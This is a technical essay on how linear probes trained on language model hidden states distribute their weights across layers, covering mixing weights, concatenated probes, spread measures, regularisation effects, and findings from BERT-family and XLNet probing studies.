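# How linear probe weights are distributed across the layers of language models, and why

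## Probe weights, layers and how to measure their spread

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network. If the probe predicts some property of the input well, such as a word's part of speech, then the activations encode that property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Language models process text in a series of layers, often thirty or more, each with its own activations. A probe that takes the activations of every layer as input learns weights for each layer, and those weights may be concentrated in a few layers or spread over many.

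Researchers have treated the resulting pattern as a map of where information is located in a model. Whether the map is accurate depends on what causes the pattern. Possible causes include the information in each layer and the model's training task, but also factors that have little to do with the model, such as the penalty a researcher adds to keep the probe's weights small.

### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

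A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs probabilities for tokens. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token (a list of 4,096 numbers in a mid-sized model such as Llama-3.1-8B), then passes these vectors through its layers in order. In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens' vectors into each vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately.

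For probing, the important fact is that a layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + g_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token after layer $\ell$. The starting vector from the lookup table is $h_0$, and $g_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update in this additive form and also gives the model's last step. The model normalises the final hidden state $h_L$, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and applies a softmax, which turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, the probabilities of the next token.

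The hidden state after layer $\ell$ is $h_0 + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_\ell$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer deletes it, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. So the hidden state after layer 20 normally still contains much of what the hidden state after layer 10 contained. Layers that hold the same usable information are redundant, and much of what follows depends on that redundancy.

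A feature from layer 3 may survive in the sum to layer 30, but *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the network cannot separate layer 3's output from the rest. Some newer designs, called attention residuals, remove this restriction by giving each part of a layer a learned weighted combination of all earlier outputs. In these models, a later hidden state need not contain the earlier ones.

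Developers set a model's parameters by training it on a task, called its training objective. Most current models learn to predict the next token. BERT, an older Google model used in many probing studies, learned mainly to fill in masked tokens in a text. In both cases the training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 1 bit when that probability is one half and about 6.6 bits when it is one in a hundred.

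### What a linear probe is

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a method that uses two models and two datasets. The original model is first trained on one dataset for its own task. The researcher then runs it on a second dataset, labeled for the property of interest, and records its hidden states. The second model, the probe, is a classifier trained to predict the labels from those hidden states. The original model stays frozen, so training the probe doesn't change the hidden states.

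The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. At each layer $k$ they fitted

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a vector of offsets, and they trained both to minimise cross-entropy. This is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the sixteenth and last, with hardly a step backwards. The idea was in the air at the time. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word vectors, and notes that several groups working on language took it up in parallel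 with Alain and Bengio.

The method for training linear probes has changed little in ten years. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into a model's processing, then trains a nine-way logistic regression (a linear probe followed by a softmax) to identify the sentence from the residual stream at the last prompt token. The language model's weights stay fixed, and accuracy is measured on held-out trials.

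Alain and Bengio found that their probes did better at deeper layers, even though processing an input in more steps cannot create information about it. They explain this by saying that probes measure how conveniently the information is arranged for a linear classifier, rather than how much of it there is. In a transformer, a single token's hidden state can also gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. A probe can also score well without a well-trained model. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, random, untrained layers were enough to cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

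The probe may also memorise its training data. Belinkov reviews a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, which trains the same probe on random labels for the words and subtracts that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tend to do better on this test than more complex ones, which is a major reason to keep probes linear. A probe can show that hidden states correlate with labels, but not that the model uses the property.

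### Three designs for many layers

The simplest way to cover a whole model is to train a separate probe on each layer. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, did this with six open models, training each probe to separate grammatical sentences from corrupted ones and then keeping the layer that scored best on held-out data. This method produces an accuracy curve with one score per layer. Each score measures the layer's informativeness, or how well a linear classifier predicts the property from that layer alone. The method doesn't produce a distribution of weights over layers, because the weights for different layers are never fitted together in one probe.

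Mixing weights put the layers into competition. The technique comes from ELMo, a language model of 2018 that Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) describe in *Deep contextualized word representations*. Each layer gets one learned number $a_\ell$, a softmax turns these numbers into positive weights $s_\ell$ that sum to 1, and the layers collapse into one averaged vector:

$$h = \gamma \sum_\ell s_\ell\, h_\ell$$

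The factor $\gamma$ rescales the whole vector. A single classifier, shared by all layers, takes $h$ as its input and is trained together with the mixing weights. If the classifier is one linear layer, this method adds only one parameter per layer to an ordinary probe. The weights $s_\ell$ already form a distribution over layers. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) applied the technique to BERT, where it became a common way to study which layers matter for which property.

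A concatenated probe joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector and gives each number in it a separate weight. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained such probes on BERT and three other models in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. For the smaller version of BERT, with 768 numbers in each of 13 layers (counting the embedding), the probe had 9,984 weights for every label. Wang and colleagues also trained a concatenated probe on their newer models, alongside the layer-by-layer ones. This design also gives a distribution over layers once the researcher adds up the weights within each layer.

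A probe with mixing weights is a restricted form of the concatenated probe. If the shared linear layer has weights $v$, then layer $\ell$ effectively has the weights $\gamma s_\ell v$. Every layer therefore has the same pattern of weights, scaled up or down but never with its sign reversed relative to the others. A concatenated probe can use a different pattern at each layer, which helps if the model stores a property along different directions at different depths, but it has many more weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a concatenated probe for a yes-or-no property has about 131,000 weights, while Wang and colleagues had at most 80,000 training examples. With more weights than examples, many different settings can fit the training data perfectly, so something other than the data must determine which one is learned.

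### Measuring the spread

A layer share is the fraction of a probe's total weight that falls on one layer. For mixing weights the share $p_\ell$ is simply $s_\ell$. For a concatenated probe one can add up absolute values:

$$p_\ell = \frac{\sum_i |w_{\ell,i}|}{\sum_k \sum_i |w_{k,i}|}$$

where $w_{\ell,i}$ is the weight on the $i$-th number in layer $\ell$. One could equally add up squares, which exaggerates the differences between layers, so two studies are only comparable if they count in the same way.

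Given the shares, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log_2 p_\ell$$

and the effective number of layers is $2^H$. If all the weight sits on one layer, $H = 0$ and the effective number is 1. If $L$ layers have equal shares, $H = \log_2 L$ and the effective number is $L$. The centre of gravity is the average layer index, weighted by share:

$$C = \sum_\ell \ell\, p_\ell$$

In a four-layer model with weight shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first layer contributes $0.7 \times 0.515 = 0.36$ bits to the entropy and each of the others contributes $0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.33$, for a total of 1.36 bits. That makes about 2.6 effective layers, even though one layer has 70% of the weight. The centre of gravity is $0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6$. Swapping the shares of layers 1 and 4 leaves the entropy unchanged but shifts the centre of gravity to 3.4.

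So entropy ignores position, and the centre of gravity ignores spread. The second omission causes more trouble, because papers often report the centre of gravity alone. Here are three profiles over five layers:

| Shares on layers 1 to 5 | Entropy (bits) | Effective layers | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.32 | 5 | 3 |

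Weights concentrated on the middle layer, spread evenly across all layers, or split equally between the first and last layers all have the same centre of gravity. To measure spread, Tenney and colleagues, who defined the centre of gravity for mixing weights, also reported the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from a uniform distribution. This equals the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy, so it carries the same information as the effective number of layers. It is zero for uniform weights and high for concentrated ones. Tenney and colleagues counted layers from 0, the embedding. Counting from 1 instead raises the centre of gravity by one, and comparing models of different depth requires dividing it by the number of layers.

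Whichever summary statistic we use, the spread of a probe's weights can depend on whether we count hidden states or the updates that layers add to the residual stream. The hidden state $h_4$ is the sum of the initial state $h_0$ and the updates $g_1$ to $g_4$ from the first four layers, so a weight on $h_4$ is also a weight on each of these terms. A probe that puts all its weight on the last of four hidden states therefore has one effective layer if we count hidden states, but it weights $h_0$ and all four updates equally.

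A probe can also put a lot of weight on a layer that is uninformative by itself. Suppose the hidden state after layer 1 is pure noise $n$, unrelated to the property, and layer 2 adds the signal $s$, so that $h_2 = n + s$. A single-layer probe on layer 1 does no better than chance. A concatenated probe can recover the signal exactly by computing $h_2 - h_1 = s$, with a weight of $-1$ on layer 1 and $+1$ on layer 2, so half of its weight is on layer 1. Mixing weights cannot be negative, so the best solution moves all the weight towards layer 2. The same hidden states therefore give two effective layers with the concatenated probe and about one with mixing weights. Even when weights and informativeness are both measured soundly, going from one to the other is always an inference.

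### What regularisation does to redundant layers

Convexity guarantees that a probe reaches the lowest possible loss, but when layers are redundant, many different sets of weights reach it. *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, machine-learning lecture notes by Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), gives a minimal example. Suppose the best prediction from a single feature $x_1$ is $4x_1$, and we add an exact copy, $x_2$. Then $4x_1$, $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and $x_1 + 3x_2$ all make the same predictions, so they fit the data equally well.

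The choice between them depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers add to the loss to stop a probe from overfitting. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. The weight pairs (4, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 3) have squared sums of 16, 8 and 10, so the L2 penalty is lowest for the even split. Their absolute values all sum to 4, so the L1 penalty is the same for all three.

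Layers of a real model are not exact copies, and they can differ in scale. Let layer 2 be layer 1 multiplied by a positive constant $c$, so that $x_2 = c\,x_1$, and let the signal to recover be $x_1$ itself. Any weights with $w_1 + c\,w_2 = 1$ do the job. To find the pair with the smallest squares, substitute $w_1 = 1 - c\,w_2$ into $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and set the derivative with respect to $w_2$ to zero:

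$$-2c\,(1 - c\,w_2) + 2w_2 = 0$$

which gives

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1+c^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{c}{1+c^2}$$

With $c = 1$, both weights are one half, and with $c = 3$ they are 0.1 and 0.3. Each layer's contribution to the probe's score is its weight times its scale, so at $c = 3$ layer 1 contributes $0.1 \times 1$, or 10%, and layer 2 contributes $0.3 \times 3$, or 90%, even though the layers are equally informative because each is a rescaled version of the other. A stronger penalty shrinks both weights but leaves their ratio at $c$. The effective number of layers falls from 2 at $c = 1$ to about 1.8 at $c = 3$ if computed from absolute weights, or about 1.4 if computed from squared weights.

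An L1 penalty goes further. Along the line $w_1 + c\,w_2 = 1$, with neither weight negative, the sum $w_1 + w_2$ equals $1 - (c-1)\,w_2$. When $c > 1$, this sum falls as $w_2$ grows, so the penalty is smallest when $w_1$ is zero and all the weight is on layer 2, the larger layer. For $c = 3$, the sum is then $1/3$, compared with 1 when the probe uses only layer 1. An L1-penalised probe can therefore have an effective layer count of one even when the same information is available in two layers.

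Researchers can remove the scale difference before training. Wang and colleagues standardise each number in the hidden state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for their single-layer probes, and doing the same to every layer of a concatenated probe would bring $c$ back to 1. How much scale matters in real models has to be measured. Layers that repeat each other remain redundant after standardising, and an L2 penalty will then spread the weight evenly over them.

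An even spread is not always an artefact of the penalty. If each layer holds a noisy copy of the same signal and the errors are independent, averaging the copies reduces the noise. Kempe and Rosenberg note that the mean of three such copies has one third of the variance of any one of them. With an L1 penalty, the division of weight among near-copies can be unstable. In their example, which has two groups of three features correlated at about 0.97 within each group, the division within a group looks almost arbitrary, and small changes in the data can shift it considerably. The elastic net, which Durrani and colleagues used for their concatenated probes, combines the L1 and L2 penalties and behaves somewhere between the two.

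Mixing weights have a similar problem. If all layers were identical, averaging them would give the same vector whatever the weights $s_\ell$, so training would leave the weights at their starting values or wherever a penalty pulled them. Peters and colleagues found that a large L2 penalty on the layer weights (a coefficient of 1) reduced the mixture to a plain average, while a small one (0.001) let the weights vary by task. On a question-answering benchmark, the plain average scored 85.0, the lightly penalized weights 85.2, and the top layer alone 84.7. The 0.2-point gap between the first two suggests that accuracy only loosely constrains how the weight is distributed across layers, although the downstream models were much larger than linear probes and ELMo has only three layers to mix.

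### Three explanations for the pattern

Penalty and scale are features of the measurement, so their effects have to be accounted for before the weights can be used to explain anything about a model. One explanation for the distribution of weights is the training objective, because a model that learns to predict the next token arranges information across its layers differently from one that learns to fill in masked tokens. Another is the cross-entropy loss, which Alain and Bengio argue acts directly on the last layer and makes earlier layers linearly separable only as a by-product, so usable features should gather in the late layers. The third, which Tenney and colleagues used to interpret their mixing weights, is that a layer gets a larger weight because it contains more information about the property.

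## BERT's mixing weights: a shifting centre and a nearly flat profile

The earliest form of the informativeness explanation comes from the BERT study by Tenney and colleagues. Later studies applied their method to other languages and kinds of label. One of them covered 247 tasks and found weights that barely differed from layer to layer, which makes it much harder to treat a higher weight as evidence that a layer holds more information.

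### Eight tasks on BERT

Tenney and colleagues used eight labelling tasks on English text. Three are grammatical: parts of speech, types of phrase (constituents), and the grammatical relation between two words (dependencies). The other five depend more on meaning: entity types such as person or organisation, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), semantic proto-roles (properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose), and the relation between two nouns, such as cause and effect.

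In all eight tasks, the probe receives the vectors for one or two spans of words and predicts a label, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come through BERT. Each task has its own 25 mixing weights, one for the embedding and one for each of the 24 layers of BERT-large, the bigger version of the model. The classifier that reads the mixture is a small neural network, so these are not linear probes in the strict sense.

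The centre of gravity was lowest for parts of speech and rose through constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Older language-processing software ran these steps in roughly the same order, with each program passing its output to the next. This is the "classical pipeline" of the paper's title.

Mixing weights come entirely from the training data, and they do not show how deep into the model a probe must read to get an example right. To estimate that, Tenney and colleagues trained a second series of probes on each task. The first reads only the embedding, the next reads the embedding and layer 1, and so on up to the full model, always with mixing weights over the available layers. If $S_\ell$ is the score on held-out data of the probe that reads up to layer $\ell$, the gain from that layer is $\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}$, and the expected layer is

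$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

This is roughly the average layer at which the probe starts to label an example correctly, excluding examples it gets right from the embedding alone and examples it never gets right.

Suppose the embedding gives a score of 80, layer 1 raises it to 90, layer 2 to 92 and layer 10 to 95, while the other layers add nothing. The gains are 10, 2 and 3, so the expected layer is $(1 \times 10 + 2 \times 2 + 10 \times 3)/15 \approx 2.9$. A probe with access to every layer might still put most of its weight on layer 10, because in a residual stream that layer's hidden state contains most of the information behind the early gains as well as the information behind the late one.

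In BERT-large, expected layer and centre of gravity put the five tasks from parts of speech to coreference in the same order but pointed to different parts of the model. For many tasks, the largest gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics and only the hard cases need more processing. They also found that the highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. I would expect this from redundancy alone. It means that a high weight can mark the layer where information has finished accumulating, even if earlier layers supplied most of it.

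Entity labelling fits the pipeline less well. Layer 1 was enough for many examples, but a long tail of others needed deeper layers. The mixing weights were only slightly larger for high layers.

The weights were flattest, and close to uniform, for two of the semantic tasks, relations and proto-roles. Scores on these tasks kept improving through nearly all the layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest either that BERT may have trouble representing the right abstraction or that semantic information may be inherently harder to localise. The centre of gravity is of little use for these tasks, since any flat profile over layers 0 to 24 has its centre near layer 12.

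### Smooth curves in Dutch

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) tested whether the pattern holds outside English by probing two 12-layer models on Dutch text. BERTje was trained only on Dutch, and mBERT on 104 languages. They used four tasks (parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference) and six datasets. Their probes contained a small recurrent network, so they were even further from linear than those of Tenney and colleagues.

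The tasks came in roughly the same order as in English. De Vries and colleagues stress the shape of the profiles. A probe with mixing weights has no information about the order of the layers, yet the weights formed smooth curves when arranged in layer order. They rose to a peak between layers 5 and 9 and fell towards the end. De Vries and colleagues infer that the model gradually adds useful information and later gradually removes it.

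The way that mixing weights learn gives a reason for the smoothness. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the probe's loss and $\bar h = \sum_\ell s_\ell h_\ell$ the average before rescaling. For one token, the gradient on the number $a_k$ behind layer $k$'s weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_k} = \gamma\, s_k\,(h_k - \bar h)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

If layers $k-1$ and $k$ have the same weight, their gradients differ only through $h_k - h_{k-1}$, the update that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. When that update is small along the directions the classifier reads, the two weights move almost together and the curve is smooth. The curves therefore support the idea of gradual change. But a layer that amplifies a signal already present has the same effect on the gradient as one that adds new information, so the weights cannot distinguish the two.

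De Vries and colleagues suggest that the curves fall at the end because a model trained to fill in masked tokens must finally turn its generalisations back into specific word pieces, which makes information about grammar less accessible in the last layers. They did not test this interpretation by changing the training objective, but it is compatible with the results from their second series of probes, built like Tenney's, whose accuracy also stopped improving when they reached the last layers.

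The weights of mBERT always peaked earlier than those of BERTje. De Vries and colleagues warn against comparing these peaks with the centres of gravity that Tenney and colleagues published, because the two match only if the weights have a roughly normal distribution.

### The same words with different labels

*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) showed that the weights depend partly on how linguists have chosen to annotate a property. If the weights reflect where a model stores information, they should depend on the model and the property. The paper used mBERT and a probe much closer to linear, which maps the mixed vectors to the labels with no hidden layer.

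In Kuznetsov and Gurevych's main task, the probe is given a verb and one of its participants and predicts the participant's semantic role. They had labels for the same English sentences from three of the competing schemes linguists use to name roles. PropBank uses a few numbered roles and stays close to syntax (five labels in their data). VerbNet has general roles such as Agent and Instrument (23 labels). FrameNet defines roles separately for each type of situation, such as Buyer and Seller in a purchase (189 labels).

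Kuznetsov and Gurevych learned separate mixing weights for the verb and the participant under three labelling schemes, PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet. The participant's weights mostly favoured the same layers as a dependency probe under all three schemes. The verb's weights also favoured those layers with PropBank labels, but with VerbNet and FrameNet labels they moved to lower layers, which probes for word identity also favour. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's explanation is that VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by meaning, so the probe needs to identify the verb.

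The PropBank scheme gave different results in two languages. For German verbs, the PropBank weights were similar to those for VerbNet and FrameNet. The German labels derive from a corpus annotated with FrameNet, and they keep roles consistent within each type of situation, which may have led the probe to rely more on verb meaning.

The hidden states for the English sentences were identical under all three schemes, so the move to lower layers must come from the labels. This is compatible with the informativeness explanation, because predicting different labels requires different information. But it means that a claim like "BERT handles semantic roles at layer $\ell$" is valid only for a specified scheme and token.

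Kuznetsov and Gurevych also treated eleven proto-role properties as separate tasks. The verb's weights showed no clear preference for any layers, much as Tenney and colleagues had found. The participant's weights followed the dependency pattern for some properties, mostly those typical of agents, which tend to be grammatical subjects. A single set of weights for both words would have blended these two profiles.

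### 247 tasks and almost equal weights

None of these three studies quantifies in its text how flat its profiles are. The best source for that is *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023), which built 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task was to predict one grammatical feature of one kind of word, such as the case of Hungarian nouns or the tense of English verbs. Each had 2,000 training sentences. The models were mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar 12-layer model also trained to fill in masked tokens. The probe took a weighted average of the embedding and the 12 layers, using 13 mixing weights, and passed it to a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Replacing this network with a linear classifier changed average accuracy by less than 0.25 percentage points, but Acs and colleagues did not make the same comparison for the mixing weights.

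Across all the tasks, the largest ratio between the highest and lowest of the 13 weights was 2.22 for mBERT and 2.24 for XLM-RoBERTa. The lowest entropy was 3.62 bits for both models, compared with 3.70 bits for 13 equal weights. Even the most concentrated profiles were therefore spread over an effective $2^{3.62} \approx 12.3$ of the 13 layers.

The two figures are consistent. For 13 weights whose largest is 2.22 times the smallest, entropy is lowest when five layers have the largest weight and the other eight have the smallest. That minimum is about 3.59 bits, or 12.0 effective layers.

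Acs and colleagues found that the higher layers had more weight in all 50 of the tasks with the largest ratios. The pipeline picture predicts more weight on the lower layers, because case, gender, number and tense are low-level properties that a classical pipeline would settle early. The greater weight on higher layers does agree with the results of their single-layer probes. A probe on the embedding or one of the lowest layers was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the probe on the weighted average, and the gap shrank to almost nothing in the upper layers.

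The informativeness explanation correctly predicts the direction of the weights here, but predicts their size poorly. A layer that scored 10 points lower on its own still received at least 45% as much weight as the most favoured layer. This does little harm when layers are redundant. If the upper layers carry a clear signal, averaging them with weaker layers leaves that signal in the mixture, and the classifier can adjust to its size.

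Another possible cause of the flatness is short training. With 2,000 sentences in batches of 128, one pass through the data takes 16 steps, and training stopped after 22 passes on average, or about 350 steps. Acs and colleagues used the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, which typically moves a parameter by at most about 0.001 per step. If the 13 numbers start out equal, as is usual, each can move by about 0.35 in either direction. If one rises by 0.35 and another falls by 0.35, the ratio of their softmax weights is $e^{0.7} \approx 2.0$, barely below the largest ratio Acs and colleagues observed.

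I cannot tell from this how much flatter the profiles are than they would be after long training. About 2% of all the runs in the study continued to the limit of 200 passes, which is long enough to produce far larger ratios, but those runs may include baselines and sentences with masked words. The proto-role probes of Kuznetsov and Gurevych are better evidence that short training does not fully explain the flatness. They trained for several thousand steps at Adam's default learning rate, which is also 0.001, and the weights on the verb's side still did not clearly favour any layer. A direct test would be to start the 13 numbers from an uneven profile and check whether training flattens it.

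The remaining differences between tasks are partly consistent across models. When Acs and colleagues ranked the 247 tasks by the entropy of their weights, the rankings for mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa had a correlation of 0.63, so something about a task makes its profile slightly more or less even in both models.

### How the centre moves when the weights hardly do

A centre of gravity can shift noticeably while the profile stays nearly flat. The table gives three invented profiles over layers 0 to 12. In the first and last, the weights change by equal steps from layer to layer, and the largest weight is 2.22 times the smallest, the same ratio as in the most uneven mBERT task.

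| Profile | Smallest and largest share | Effective layers | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling with depth | 4.8% and 10.6% | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| Equal | 7.7% and 7.7% | 13 | 6.0 |
| Rising with depth | 4.8% and 10.6% | 12.6 | 6.9 |

If a set of tasks had weights that tilted by intermediate amounts, their centres would fall in order between 5.1 and 6.9. A chart of those centres would look like a sequence of processing stages, even though every probe spread its weight over nearly the whole model.

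There is a general limit on this effect. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the layer shares from a uniform profile, in bits, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the layer index when all shares are equal. Then

$$|C - C_{\text{equal}}| \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \ln 2 \cdot D}$$

For layers 0 to 12, $\sigma = \sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$. The most concentrated profile in the morphology study has $D \approx 0.08$, so its centre could lie up to about 1.25 layers on either side of 6. For the 25 hidden states of BERT-large, $\sigma = \sqrt{52} \approx 7.2$, and a profile with the same divergence could have its centre up to 2.4 layers on either side of 12. This window is nearly five layers wide, yet the profile still has 23.7 effective layers out of 25. A centre inside the window is compatible with almost no localisation, and only the divergence can show whether a task is more concentrated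 than that.

The order of the centres can still be informative. If the weights tilt further towards later layers for coreference than for parts of speech, and do so again in another language, then later hidden states are probably somewhat more useful for coreference, at least to this kind of probe. The tilt is only a comparison between tasks, so it doesn't show that coreference is located at a particular layer, though the "layer" label on the axis can suggest that it does.

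A profile that is flat over hidden states is far from flat over the updates that each layer adds. An equal average of the 13 hidden states includes the embedding 13 times, the update from layer 1 twelve times and the update from layer 12 only once. The embedding therefore gets 14.3% of the total weight, the last layer's update gets 1.1%, and the centre of gravity falls from layer 6 to layer 4. These numbers are approximate for BERT, which rescales each sum after adding to it. Differences in scale between layers can distort the profile further.

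### Claims that a task is solved at one layer

"BERT solves this task at layer 5" could mean that layer 5 is the peak of the mixing weights, their centre, the expected layer, or the layer with the best single-layer accuracy. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) compared two accuracy-based measures on seven BERT models, each trained on a different language. For each layer, they measured the probe's accuracy on that layer alone and the gain from combining it with the previous layer, compared with using the previous layer alone. They did not use mixing weights, so their results concern only how informative the layers are.

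One pair of tasks separated words that carry their most common part-of-speech tag from words that do not, such as "book" used as a verb. Models were expected to need more layers for the unusual tags. Accuracy did peak later for them on average, at layer 6.1 compared with 3.6 for common tags, but the largest gain came earlier, at layer 1.3 compared with 2.1. For both kinds of word, the first three layers supplied about 76% of the total gain. The best layer for unusual tags also varied across models, from 4 to 11. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that their results raise questions about the validity of probing at large. That seems to me too strong, but the results are evidence against naming a single layer on the basis of a single model.

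An average over a whole test set also hides differences between individual words. De Vries and colleagues trained 26 single-layer probes for Dutch parts of speech, one for each of the 13 hidden states in each model, and compared their mistakes. All 26 were right on 85% of the test words. On the other 1,720 words, the mistakes changed from layer to layer. In a sentence where *maar* ("but") is a conjunction, for example, the BERTje probes took it for an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 and got it right at the others, so there is no single layer at which BERTje "solves" the tag for a word like this. Nouns and adjectives became harder to tell apart in later layers, while accuracy on closed classes of words, such as determiners, levelled off around layer 6.

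## One probe over all neurons: BERT spread out, XLNet concentrated

A probe with mixing weights learns one number per layer, and on BERT those numbers ended up nearly equal. A probe trained on the concatenated layers can weight each neuron separately. When Durrani and colleagues trained such probes on four models, the distribution of the most important neurons across layers differed between models. In BERT these neurons came from every layer, while in XLNet, a model of the same size with a different training objective, they came mostly from a few layers.

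### One weight per neuron and label

In this literature, a neuron is one of the numbers in a hidden state. BERT-base and XLNet-base each have 9,984 neurons across all layers. Durrani and colleagues also used two smaller models, ELMo and T-ELMo, with 1,024 neurons per layer. ELMo is a recurrent network with three layers, and T-ELMo is its transformer version with seven.

Every probe assigns labels to single words. Part-of-speech tagging has 44 labels, and semantic tagging has 73, such as location or event. Chunking marks where short phrases begin and continue, using 22 labels. CCG supertagging gives each word one of 1,272 categories that describe how it combines with the words around it, which is almost as demanding as parsing the sentence. The probe has a weight for every pair of neuron and label, about 439,000 for part-of-speech tagging and 12.7 million for supertagging. Training minimises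 cross-entropy plus an elastic-net penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid w_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct label of word $w_i$, $\theta$ holds the weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 term pulls every weight towards zero with a constant force $\lambda_1$, and the L2 term with a force $2\lambda_2|\theta|$ that grows with the weight. The two forces are equal for a weight of size $\lambda_1/(2\lambda_2)$. Below that size the L1 term dominates and drives weights to exactly zero, and above it the L2 term dominates and evens out the weights of correlated neurons.

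To choose the strengths, Durrani and colleagues trained a probe for each pair of values on a grid, ranked its neurons, and computed

$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

$A_t$ is the probe's accuracy when only its top 20% of neurons stay active, and $A_b$ its accuracy with only the bottom 20%. $A_l$ is the accuracy with all neurons, and $A_z$ the accuracy of a probe trained without any penalty. The score therefore rises with the gap between top and bottom neurons, and falls by only half a point for each point of accuracy lost to the penalty. On BERT's part-of-speech probe, the gap on test data was 73 points. This search favours penalties that make a probe depend on a small set of neurons, so part of the concentration it finds comes from how the penalties were chosen.

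The search ran separately for every model and task, but it found the same values for BERT and XLNet in three of the four tasks. For part-of-speech and semantic tagging, $\lambda_1$ was 0.001 and $\lambda_2$ was 0.01, which puts the balance point at a weight of 0.05. For supertagging, the values were 0.00001 and 0.000001, which puts it at 5, a size that few weights are likely to reach. The two models differed only in chunking, where the L2 strength was ten times higher for XLNet. Separate tuning is therefore a minor concern when comparing BERT with XLNet on the same task. It is a serious concern when comparing tasks, because the L1 penalty was 100 times stronger for part-of-speech tagging than for supertagging, and the L2 penalty was 10,000 times stronger.

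### From weights to a ranking

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) developed the ranking method on translation models and recurrent language models in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* For each label, the algorithm sorts the neurons by absolute weight and takes the smallest set that makes up some percentage of that label's total weight. It pools these sets over all labels, then raises the percentage step by step and adds new neurons to the ranking as they appear.

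Suppose a probe has four neurons and two labels, with these absolute weights:

| Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Verb | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

At a threshold of 50%, the noun set contains only neuron 1 and the verb set only neuron 4. Raising the threshold to 80% adds neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 4 ranks at the top, although its total weight over both labels is the smallest of the four. The ranking treats every label equally, regardless of how large its weights are or how rare it is, so the neurons for interjections can rank as high as the neurons for nouns.

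This matters when computing layer shares by summing absolute weights over all labels. The journal follow-up, *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023), compared the ranking with selecting neurons by weight magnitude alone. Keeping the 20% of BERT neurons with the largest weights gave 67.9% accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, compared with 90.2% for the top 20% of the ranking. For semantic tagging and chunking on BERT, selection by magnitude did worse than random selection.

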